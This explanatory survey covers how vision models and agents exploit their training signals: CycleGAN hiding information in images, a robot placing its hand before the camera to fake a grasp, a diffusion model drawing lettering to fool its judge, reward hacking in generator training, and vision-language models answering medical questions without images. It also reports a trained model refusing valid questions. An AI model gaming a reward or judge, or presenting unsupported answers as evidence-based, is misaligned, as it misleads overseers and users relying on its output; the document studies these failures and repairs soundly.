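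Almahairi and colleagues explain that merely giving the generators random numbers would not have worked. The cycle loss compares each reconstruction with one particular original, so it penalizes any variation the random numbers cause, and the generators learn to ignore them. Their design assumes that the missing information will fit into z and that the networks will put it there. This removes the need to hide information in the picture, but the loss still does not penalize hiding it.

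Contrastive methods dispense with the return trip. The best known is CUT, short for Contrastive Unpaired Translation. It compares patches of the output with patches of the input, using a network's internal description of each. If s_ij is the similarity between output patch i and input patch j, the loss for patch i is

−log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

where τ is a constant. The loss is low when an output patch resembles the input patch from the same position more than it resembles the others. G no longer has to restore the roof dots, so F has no reason to store them. But CUT still assumes that what appears at each position in one kind of picture has a counterpart in the other, and it still uses a discriminator that rewards realistic output.

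### Features with no counterpart

Requiring realistic output causes a different problem when only one kind of picture contains a certain feature. Printed maps have place names, for example, which aerial photographs lack. If all the training maps have names, the discriminator tends to classify a map without them as fake, so F learns to invent some. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish this invention from the hidden signal. CycleGAN can hide a map's real names in the photograph it generates, then restore them when it translates that photograph back. A real photograph contains no hidden names to restore, so CycleGAN makes them up.

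StegoGAN, the program they built, moves the hidden information into the open during training:

1. A small network examines the internal description of a real map and estimates which parts have no counterpart in a photograph.
2. The program generates the photograph from the remaining parts only, and adds noise to destroy any hidden copy of the names.
3. To restore the original map, it passes the separated parts directly to the return generator.
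4. When it translates a real photograph into a map, it lends the generator the separated parts of some real map. The result can then include names that satisfy the discriminator, and the generator has no need to invent them.

When the system is in use, the generator receives only the photograph and should produce a map without names. A penalty keeps the separated parts small. Without it, the program could put the whole map into those parts and learn no translation.

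Wu and colleagues left the unmatched feature out of every test picture, so any instance in the output was false. On French maps, StegoGAN got 74.8% of pixels close to the right colour, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. On Google maps, StegoGAN added no motorways, even when 65% of the training maps contained them.

In the medical test, the models translated one type of brain scan into another. All the source scans used in training were of healthy brains, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. Measured with an automatic tumour detector, the false-positive rate per instance was 22.7% for CycleGAN, 23.0% for CUT and 4.2% for StegoGAN. CUT does not translate the image back to the source type, so omitting that step did not reduce the false tumours.

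StegoGAN depends on separating features that have a counterpart from those that don't, a distinction that Wu and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. With their settings for the French maps, only about 26% of the area that the program set aside was text. It also set aside complex features such as rivers, which do appear in photographs. The penalty's strength needs tuning, and a stronger penalty lets more false features through.

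### Virtual staining of tissue

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to examine them under a microscope. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), shows the general structure of the tissue. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) marks a particular protein but takes longer and costs more. Virtual staining uses a network to predict how tissue would look with one stain from an image of it with another. Matched images of the two stains are hard to obtain, and in *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN*, Zhao (2026) calls CycleGAN the most common choice because it doesn't need them.

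The hidden signal also appears in translations between tissue stains. In *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings*, Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues (2021) took images of kidney tissue stained with CD68, which marks immune cells called macrophages. They translated the images into PAS, a general stain that doesn't specifically mark these cells, and back again. When they added noise to the intermediate PAS image, the macrophages in the reconstructed image appeared in different but plausible places, while the underlying tissue stayed the same. The original positions must therefore have been in the faint signal.

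A real PAS slide contains no such hidden signal, so the network must place the macrophages using whatever visible clues the slide offers. An accurate round trip is poor evidence that the network can translate a real slide. Vasiljević and colleagues safely used the effect to create varied training images for a program that locates glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. Macrophages are mostly irrelevant to that task, and the program became more accurate.

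Hidden information may also interfere with other software. *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (2022) tested a program trained to outline glomeruli on PAS-stained slides. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.907 on real PAS slides but 0.683 on CD68 slides that CycleGAN had translated into PAS, although the translations looked realistic. The paper attributes the drop to hidden noise. Its measurements confirm that the translated images differ statistically from real ones, but other translation errors would also affect those measurements, so the cause remains uncertain.

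CycleGAN can also invent tissue detail that is visible and wrong, which is a separate fault from hiding accurate information that nobody can see. In *Deep learning-based transformation of the H&E stain into special stains* (2020), it drew the membranes around kidney tubules incorrectly. *Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing* (2023) describes similar errors in skin tissue. Those errors did not appear when the researchers trained CycleGAN on matched images.

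The cycle loss permits such errors because it measures only how well the second translation undoes the first. If F turned light tissue dark and dark tissue light, and G reversed the change, the loss would be zero. Huang, Benjeddou and colleagues (2025) found signs of something similar in *Preservation of Image Content in Stain-to-stain Translation for Digital Pathology*. With no other constraint on content, CycleGAN reconstructed its inputs well, but the translated images contained implausible tissue. Structural similarity in lightness between input and translation was about −0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative score means that lighter areas of the input tended to become darker areas of the output.

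They added an identity loss, which requires a generator to leave an image unchanged if it already has the target stain, and similarity rose to about 0.8. A further loss penalising any change in lightness during translation raised it to about 0.9. The last improvement is hard to interpret because the test measured almost the same property that the new loss optimised. The loss also assumes that the two stains make each part of the tissue equally light, which will be wrong wherever one stain darkens cells that the other leaves pale.

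Even a network that preserved every cell could not recover a protein that leaves no trace in the source image. Saleem, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *HistDiT* that H&E isn't specific enough to identify HER2, a protein whose level helps determine which breast-cancer patients receive the drug trastuzumab. If two tumours looked the same under H&E but had different HER2 levels, a network that gives one answer per image would be wrong about at least one of them. Tissue structure offers some clues to protein levels, so virtual stains can be better than guesses. Saleem and colleagues use a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator that refines noise into an image in steps, but they report that earlier diffusion models also produced false detail where protein levels were high.

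Matched images only partly solve the problem, because laboratories often stain two neighbouring slices of tissue instead of staining one slice twice. The slices contain different cells, and Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *USIGAN* that such weak pairs often violate CycleGAN's assumption that each stain determines the other. Contrastive methods tolerate the mismatch better, but their results still depend on how closely the slices correspond.

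Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints*, train a network on a limited number of matched images and many unmatched H&E images. For the unmatched images, they apply the Laplacian, the comparison of neighbouring pixels that Kanal's tank detector used, to the input and output and compare the results. This penalises changes to the edges of cells, but a network could satisfy it by recolouring the slide or exaggerating its outlines. They therefore add a score from CONCH, a model trained on pathology images and text, that measures how well the output fits a written description of the target stain. An image with realistic staining in the wrong cells could still do well on both measures, and only the matched images show directly where the stain belongs.

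## Systems optimised against a judge that sees only images

CONCH evaluates a virtual stain only by how the finished image looks. That limitation matters more in *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries different actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from a human or automatic judge that sees only images, the system can earn it by changing the image without doing the task. The system also produces new images as it learns, so it can encounter errors in the judge that no existing image would expose. The system does not alter the judge, unlike in reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that calculates its reward.

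### A hand between the camera and the object

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give each moment of a clip a reward that fits these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

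exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

The agent learns to maximise the predicted reward while the person keeps comparing clips of its latest behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues explain that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

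A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A fingertip 50 cm from the camera and 5 cm to one side appears at the same place in the image as the edge of an object a metre away and 10 cm to the same side. The hand can therefore seem to touch an object half a metre behind it.

Under the formula, the evaluators' mistake becomes part of the stated objective. Suppose they prefer an apparent grasp to an obvious miss in 90% of comparisons. The predictor fits these comparisons best when it assigns the apparent grasp about 2.2 more reward than the miss (the natural logarithm of 9). If the evaluators can't tell an apparent grasp from a real one, they will choose each about half the time, and the best-fitting rewards for the two are equal. The agent then gains no extra reward by learning the real grasp, which requires much finer control.

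The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem, but gives no success rates. A second camera might also have helped if the evaluator considered both views together, because a hand that lines up with the object from two directions must be close to it.

More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have fixed the grasping task, because the clips lacked the necessary information. More comparisons do help when the predictor has no examples of the agent's later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, so they covered only the agent's early play. The comparisons contained no errors, because they came from a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid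 losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

### A success classifier with missing counterexamples

A trained classifier can replace the evaluator. The user supplies pictures of the completed task, and the classifier learns to distinguish them from pictures of the uncompleted task. The robot's reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, includes a case that the robotics researcher Avi Singh described in 2019. A robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, and an image classifier judged whether it had succeeded. Instead, the robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the task was not complete. The classifier's training images of failure had not included anything like this movement.

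An ordinary held-out test would be unlikely to reveal the fault. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the pictures the robot could produce. A test on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, would probably find no mistakes. A robot that produced 100,000 would find about ten, and reinforcement learning would make it repeat the movements that led to them. Training itself therefore shifts the distribution of pictures, so the designer can't collect all the necessary counterexamples in advance.

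Singh and colleagues present a repair in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). One part treats the pictures that the robot produces during training as failures. Let p(x) be how common a picture x is among the examples of success, and q(x) how common it is among the robot's own pictures. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, its ideal output is

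p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The peculiar arm position never appears among the success examples, so p(x) is zero for that position, and its reward should disappear once the robot starts producing it. But this rule also labels the robot's real successes as failures. If the robot succeeded every time and its pictures matched the examples, p(x) and q(x) would be equal, and the classifier would give a success probability of only 0.5.

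In the other part, a person labels pictures during training. The program selects a recent picture that the classifier rates as a very likely success, and the person says whether the robot has completed the task. Checking the highest-rated pictures exposes the mistakes that would earn the robot the most reward. In Arbital's version of the tank problem, asking about borderline pictures would have left the faulty rule in place.

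People labelled between 25 and 75 pictures. On a real robot, training against the ordinary classifier succeeded 0% of the time, while the combined method reached 100% on three tasks. The method still needs pictures that show whether the task is complete. If a door looked closed but had not latched, a person labelling the pictures would make the same mistake as the classifier.

Near misses are also difficult for learned judges. In a 2018 study of game-playing agents, the reward models gave credit for shots that barely missed a spider, or for movements that seemed about to pick up a key but didn't.

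### Reward for an unfamiliar screen

A programmer can also write the image comparison by hand, as Whidden did for an agent that played Pokémon Red. The game gives few clear rewards, and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge. Whidden therefore rewarded the agent for reaching new places, using the screen as a proxy for location. According to the account in Dharna and colleagues' collection, the program shrank each screen image and compared it with a stored set. If s is the new image and s₁, s₂ and so on are the stored ones, the agent received a reward when

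min over i of ‖s − sᵢ‖ > T

where T is a threshold. The program then added the new image to the set.

This worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. But once outside, it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. Their movements kept producing screens that differed enough from the stored images, so the agent could collect rewards without travelling to the next town. If the water and the flowers each had four animation frames and two people could each stand in 20 places, there would be 4 × 4 × 20 × 20, or 6,400, possible screens.

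Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This worked because entering a new area changes much more of the screen than a few moving flowers do. It would fail if an important change, such as a small door opening, altered fewer pixels than the flowers, because any threshold low enough to reward the door would also reward the flowers.

Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a list of the objects on screen, instead of the pixels, would not have got stuck on these flowers, but they warn that it might find another endless source of novelty in the list.

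### Lettering instead of the right number of animals

An image generator has even more control over what its judge receives, because its output is the picture itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion with several rewards. When they rewarded small file sizes, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the remaining objects. When they rewarded large ones, it added fine noise. When they rewarded high scores from a model that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's appearance, the generator shifted from realistic images to artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in that model's training data were mostly artworks, so the drawings suited this reward.

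To reward pictures for matching a written prompt, the team used LLaVA, a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. LLaVA described each picture, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. For each word pᵢ in the prompt, it found the most similar word dⱼ in the description, then averaged the similarities over all n words:

(1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(pᵢ, dⱼ)

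The original generator never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike, but after training with this reward on many animals and activities together, its pictures matched such prompts much better. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned from illustrations of animals doing human activities, or that LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognise. Only the second would mean that the generator was exploiting the judge, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

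The failure was clearer when prompts specified a number of animals. The generator drew lettering that loosely resembled the requested number, in one case a misspelled "six turtles" above a picture of eight turtles. If LLaVA's description repeats the words "six turtles", every word in the prompt has a close match and the reward is high. Extra words in the description don't lower the reward, because the formula averages only over the words in the prompt.

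A *typographic attack* is an input that misleads a vision model through writing. LLaVA uses a CLIP model to extract picture features, and CLIP's reliance on the logo in pictures of garbage trucks comes from a similar sensitivity to text. Nobody designed the lettering as an attack. Some pictures with letters presumably earned slightly more reward by chance, and training made them more common. Black and colleagues left the study of such over-optimisation to later work.

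### How researchers measure the problem

Researchers who work on image generators usually call this fault *reward hacking*. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. Measuring it therefore requires a measure other than the training reward.

The easiest check is a second automatic score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), an early study, trained generators on one score and evaluated them with ImageReward, which it had not used in training. Such checks can reveal a problem that develops late in training. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), the training reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt requested. A separate measure of how well the picture matched the prompt also improved,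 but PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, fell modestly towards the end. The paper's explanation is that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous pictures that its detector can easily recognise.

Two automatic scores may share a weakness. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are both CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. If a generator trained on HPS also scores higher on PickScore, it may have exploited a flaw that both scores inherited from CLIP.

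Human comparisons are better evidence but cost more, so they are often small. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training generators to draw legible text and evaluating them with three other automatic scores. People also compared pictures for 30 prompts and preferred the proposed method's visual quality, while its text accuracy was competitive with the other methods'. With so few prompts, small differences are uncertain.

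Rising scores don't always indicate reward hacking. In *Z-Reward* (2026), the training reward rose steadily for realism, appearance, physical plausibility and match to the prompt. People who didn't know which model had made each picture also preferred the tuned model's output overall.

### When the score and human judgement diverge

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards while tracking eight scores. The rewards included HPS; GDino, which used an object detector; and ORM, which used a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

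Training on each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to that reward. GDino and ORM training lowered the scores for appearance and human preference and produced simple scenes centred on one object. HPS training lowered the scores for matching the prompt and produced vivid, oversaturated colours. After about 1,200 steps of HPS training, the scores began to collapse.

All the rewards led to pictures with structural errors, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why, the researchers collected 202 pairs, each with one picture that had such errors and one that didn't, and checked which each judge scored higher.

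| Judge | Flawless picture higher | Equal scores | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, so they offered little incentive to produce or avoid the errors. In most pairs, Aesthetic Score scored the flawed picture higher, so training on it could encourage such errors if these pairs are typical.

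Optimising for a reward can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a judge's score starts at zero and rises by one point each time a generator strengthens its colours by one step. People like some extra colour but dislike too much, so suppose their approval after x steps is x − x²/10. Approval rises with the score until x = 5, where it peaks at 2.5, then falls back to zero at x = 10, although the score has doubled. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern in real training, where scores keep rising as colours become oversaturated, errors appear and the style becomes monotonous.

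Stopping training early can prevent the worst results, but somebody has to know when to stop, and the flaw in the reward remains. Many methods instead subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. A common one is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. If those probabilities form a bell curve whose centre moves by x, the divergence grows with x². In the colour example, training would then maximise

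x − βx²

which is largest at x = 1/(2β). A β of 0.1 gives x = 5, where people are happiest. A β of 0.05 gives x = 10, where the extra colour has no benefit for them. The right value depends on human approval, which the score alone doesn't reveal.

### Repairs to the judge and to the training

Combining rewards can help when their weaknesses differ. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS and GDino together, the improvements were steadier and more moderate, but the images still had oversaturated colours and structural errors. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) likewise reports that adding a CLIP score to HPS reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

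Hong and colleagues therefore built a judge called ArtifactReward to detect the structural errors. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. The team used a program and about 200 labelled pictures to rewrite the question repeatedly until the answers separated flawed pictures from flawless ones. ArtifactReward scored the flawless picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. That comparison may favour it, because the team had tuned it on the same two kinds of picture.

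The next table shows its effect on the larger version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o, another vision-language model, gave the scores.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
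| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone improved the pictures' appearance score but made them less realistic than the original generator's. In the smaller version, however, it improved all three scores. Adding ArtifactReward consistently raised realism, but lowered the appearance score wherever HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for less exaggerated colour. But ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are both vision-language models, so these scores don't rule out errors that both miss.

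Another repair changes how training uses the scores. *GRPO*, a popular method, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and gives picture i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get weights of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Pictures with rewards of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 get the same weights, although the differences between them may be meaningless. Training can therefore reinforce tiny quirks of the judge as strongly as large improvements.

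Pref-GRPO replaces the individual scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares the pictures in a group two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In tests on the generator FLUX.1-dev, ordinary training produced oversaturated pictures with one reward and a dark style with another, while Pref-GRPO kept the generator's original style. A judge that always preferred brighter pictures would still reward brightness, however small the difference. The benefit depends on the judge being better at comparing two pictures than at scoring one.

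Researchers can also retrain the judge as the generator changes, much as Singh and colleagues did with the robot's classifier. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), the judge learns to distinguish reference pictures from the generator's latest output, so a quirk that appears only in the generated pictures should soon stop earning reward. In comparisons with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO with a fixed judge, people preferred the new method's image quality 70% of the time when both used PickScore, and its appearance 85.3% of the time when both used a reward for legible text. Some bias remained, because training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality. The method also depends on the choice of reference pictures, since a judge given only cartoons as references will reward cartoons.

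Other repairs limit how much training can change the generator. According to the survey of GRPO methods, GRPO-Guard fixes a faulty mechanism meant to stop any single update from changing the generator too much. DDRL combines the reward with ordinary training on existing pictures. Its tests used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, which is much stronger evidence than a comparison on 30 prompts.

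### How much of the improvement is real

A generator's owner can also produce several images and keep the best, without changing the model's weights. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it tuned with Flow-GRPO on a GenEval-style reward. The test used 398 new prompts, with human labels for every prompt and two automatic judges not used in training.

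In one comparison, a single picture from the tuned generator was correct as often as a person found a correct one among up to three pictures from the original. The advantage was much larger for prompts that specified an object's position: a single picture from the tuned version was correct for 92% of prompts, while a person found a correct picture among eight from the original for only 52%. The tuned version also solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 attempts, and the original solved only half of those when given 1,024 attempts. For these tasks, training on an imperfect reward taught the generator something useful.

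Choosing the best of many pictures can also exploit a judge's mistakes, even though it doesn't change the generator. Suppose one picture in 100 is correct, and an automatic judge accepts every correct picture but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 pictures, it would accept the correct one and about five wrong ones, so a picture chosen at random from those it accepted would be correct about one time in six. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected pictures by hand.

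## Vision-language models and robots that ignore one of their inputs

A vision-language model, such as one that judges generated pictures, can score well without using the image if the text usually reveals the right answer. A robot trained to follow instructions can learn to ignore them if the scene always reveals the task, because using the instructions then does little to improve its performance in training.

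### Questions that give away their answers

In *visual question answering* (VQA), a program receives a photograph and a question about it. In an early and widely used VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. One cause, according to Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, is that people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they only asked about a clock tower, for example, if they could see one.

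Each kind of question had its own usual answer, so making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have solved this problem. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". The team therefore balanced the data question by question. For each photograph and question, a worker looked at 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that uses only the question must give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

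| Program | Original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The winner recovered in the last column partly because the balanced training set was about twice as large as the original. When trained on a balanced set of the original size, it scored 56.1%. The question-only program still did far better than always answering "yes", because it could tailor its answer to each question and so be right about one photograph in many of the pairs. The balancing was also incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions (for example, bananas that aren't yellow are hard to find), and about 9% of the new photographs had the same answer as the old ones.

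### How much training gains from the picture

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how far a model can lower its loss by using the picture. With the cross-entropy loss, the gap between the best model that uses only the question Q and the best model that also uses the picture V is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is the average uncertainty about the answer A, and I is the information the picture adds to the question. Suppose the picture always settles the answer, so a model that uses it can reach a loss of zero. If the answer to a question is "yes" 98% of the time, a question-only model has a loss of about 0.10. If pairing the photographs makes "yes" and "no" equally common, the question-only loss rises to 0.69, so using the picture reduces the loss about seven times as much.

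Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the loss doesn't specify how a model should respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the picture that most often accompanies such a question.

### Diagrams and sarcastic captions

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tested 15 open models on four-choice questions about 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia. For the simplest questions, which ask the model to identify something in the diagram, they also replaced the diagram with a blank image. The models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and some did about as well as they had with the diagram. The researchers had already discarded diagrams if another model, Gemini, could answer the identification question twice without seeing them, so the remaining questions evidently still contained clues that this filter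 had not caught. Larger models tended to depend on such clues less.

Removing the picture can even raise a model's score. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) paired each of 1,000 photographs with a sarcastic caption, a literal one and a mismatched one taken from a similar photograph. A model earned credit for a photograph only if it labelled the sarcastic caption sarcastic and the mismatched one not sarcastic, so guessing would score 25%.

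| Model | With the photograph | Caption only |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.3% | 55.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2% | 2.6% |

People wrote the sarcastic captions on social media and an AI model wrote the literal ones, so the two sets differ in style. A simple classifier that saw only the captions was right 99.6% of the time. Mukhametsharip and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which makes the comparison a poor test of whether models understand sarcasm. The results also don't show that the models ignored the photographs. A model that ignored them should have scored about the same with and without them, but InternVL called almost everything "not sarcastic" when it was given the photograph.

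### Leading models without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from medical questions from the journals NEJM and JAMA. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with benchmarks including MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images |
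|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| NEJM | GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| JAMA | GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
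| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |

Asadi and colleagues' own results include two exceptions to their claim that every model they tested scored more points without images than it gained from having them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also slightly larger than its score without images. Still, the scores without images on both benchmarks are well above the 20% expected from guessing.

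The prompts in these tests required the models to choose an answer, so the scores don't show whether a model would otherwise have pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues tested this separately by asking 200 open questions, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray, without attaching an image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants answered more than 60% of the questions on average without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. The researchers call this a *mirage*. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

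A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat apps until the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A failed upload could produce the same situation if the software still reported an attachment. With the attachment line in the prompt, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal", but it also often diagnosed urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma.

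### Guessing, memory and neglect

A model may answer correctly without the picture because the questions are guessable, because it has memorised them, or because it has learned to ignore pictures. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

The clearest evidence that questions can be guessed without the image comes from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned how the benchmark's questions and answers tend to go together. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

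Guessable questions are hard to remove from a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the filter also discards many questions that require the image. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, partly because the filter tends to keep difficult questions and those with misleading wording. Another common method is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than with the question alone, so this method may leave guessable questions in place.

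It is harder to tell how much a model relies on memory. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, many as short as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, against 20% for guessing. Its score fell to 20.0% when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had depended on the original set of options. It may have seen the published question before and recognised it by its options, or the right answer may tend to stand out among the wrong ones that examiners choose. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which fits either explanation. Testing models on new, unpublished questions by the same examiners would help to distinguish the two.

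A model that can answer a question by guessing or from memory may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to label cases where the model may have ignored it, and treats the label only as a proxy. If a question is easy to guess, the two answers may match even though the model used the image.

Changing the image is a better test, similar to the cue-conflict tests for shape and texture. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the image would have kept giving its old answers and scored close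 to zero, so both models must have used the new image in many of the questions.

### Training a model to decline

One repair withholds a model's unsupported answers without changing the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah et al., 2026) used a CLIP model to measure how well each question matched the image. Across ten kinds of question, 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, and this detector reduced the rate to 7.5%.

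Ahmed and colleagues instead changed the training data. They paired each question in turn with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. They trained the model to answer in the first case and refuse in the other three. The table shows how versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded after training on different parts of this data. The first three columns of figures give the share of responses that treated an unsuitable picture as evidence, and the last gives refusals when the picture was right.

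| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Refusals with the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Further training on correct pictures alone made the fault much worse, because every example rewarded answering. Adding blank pictures taught the model to refuse only when the picture was blank. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the correct picture helped little, leaving an overall mirage rate of 77.3%.

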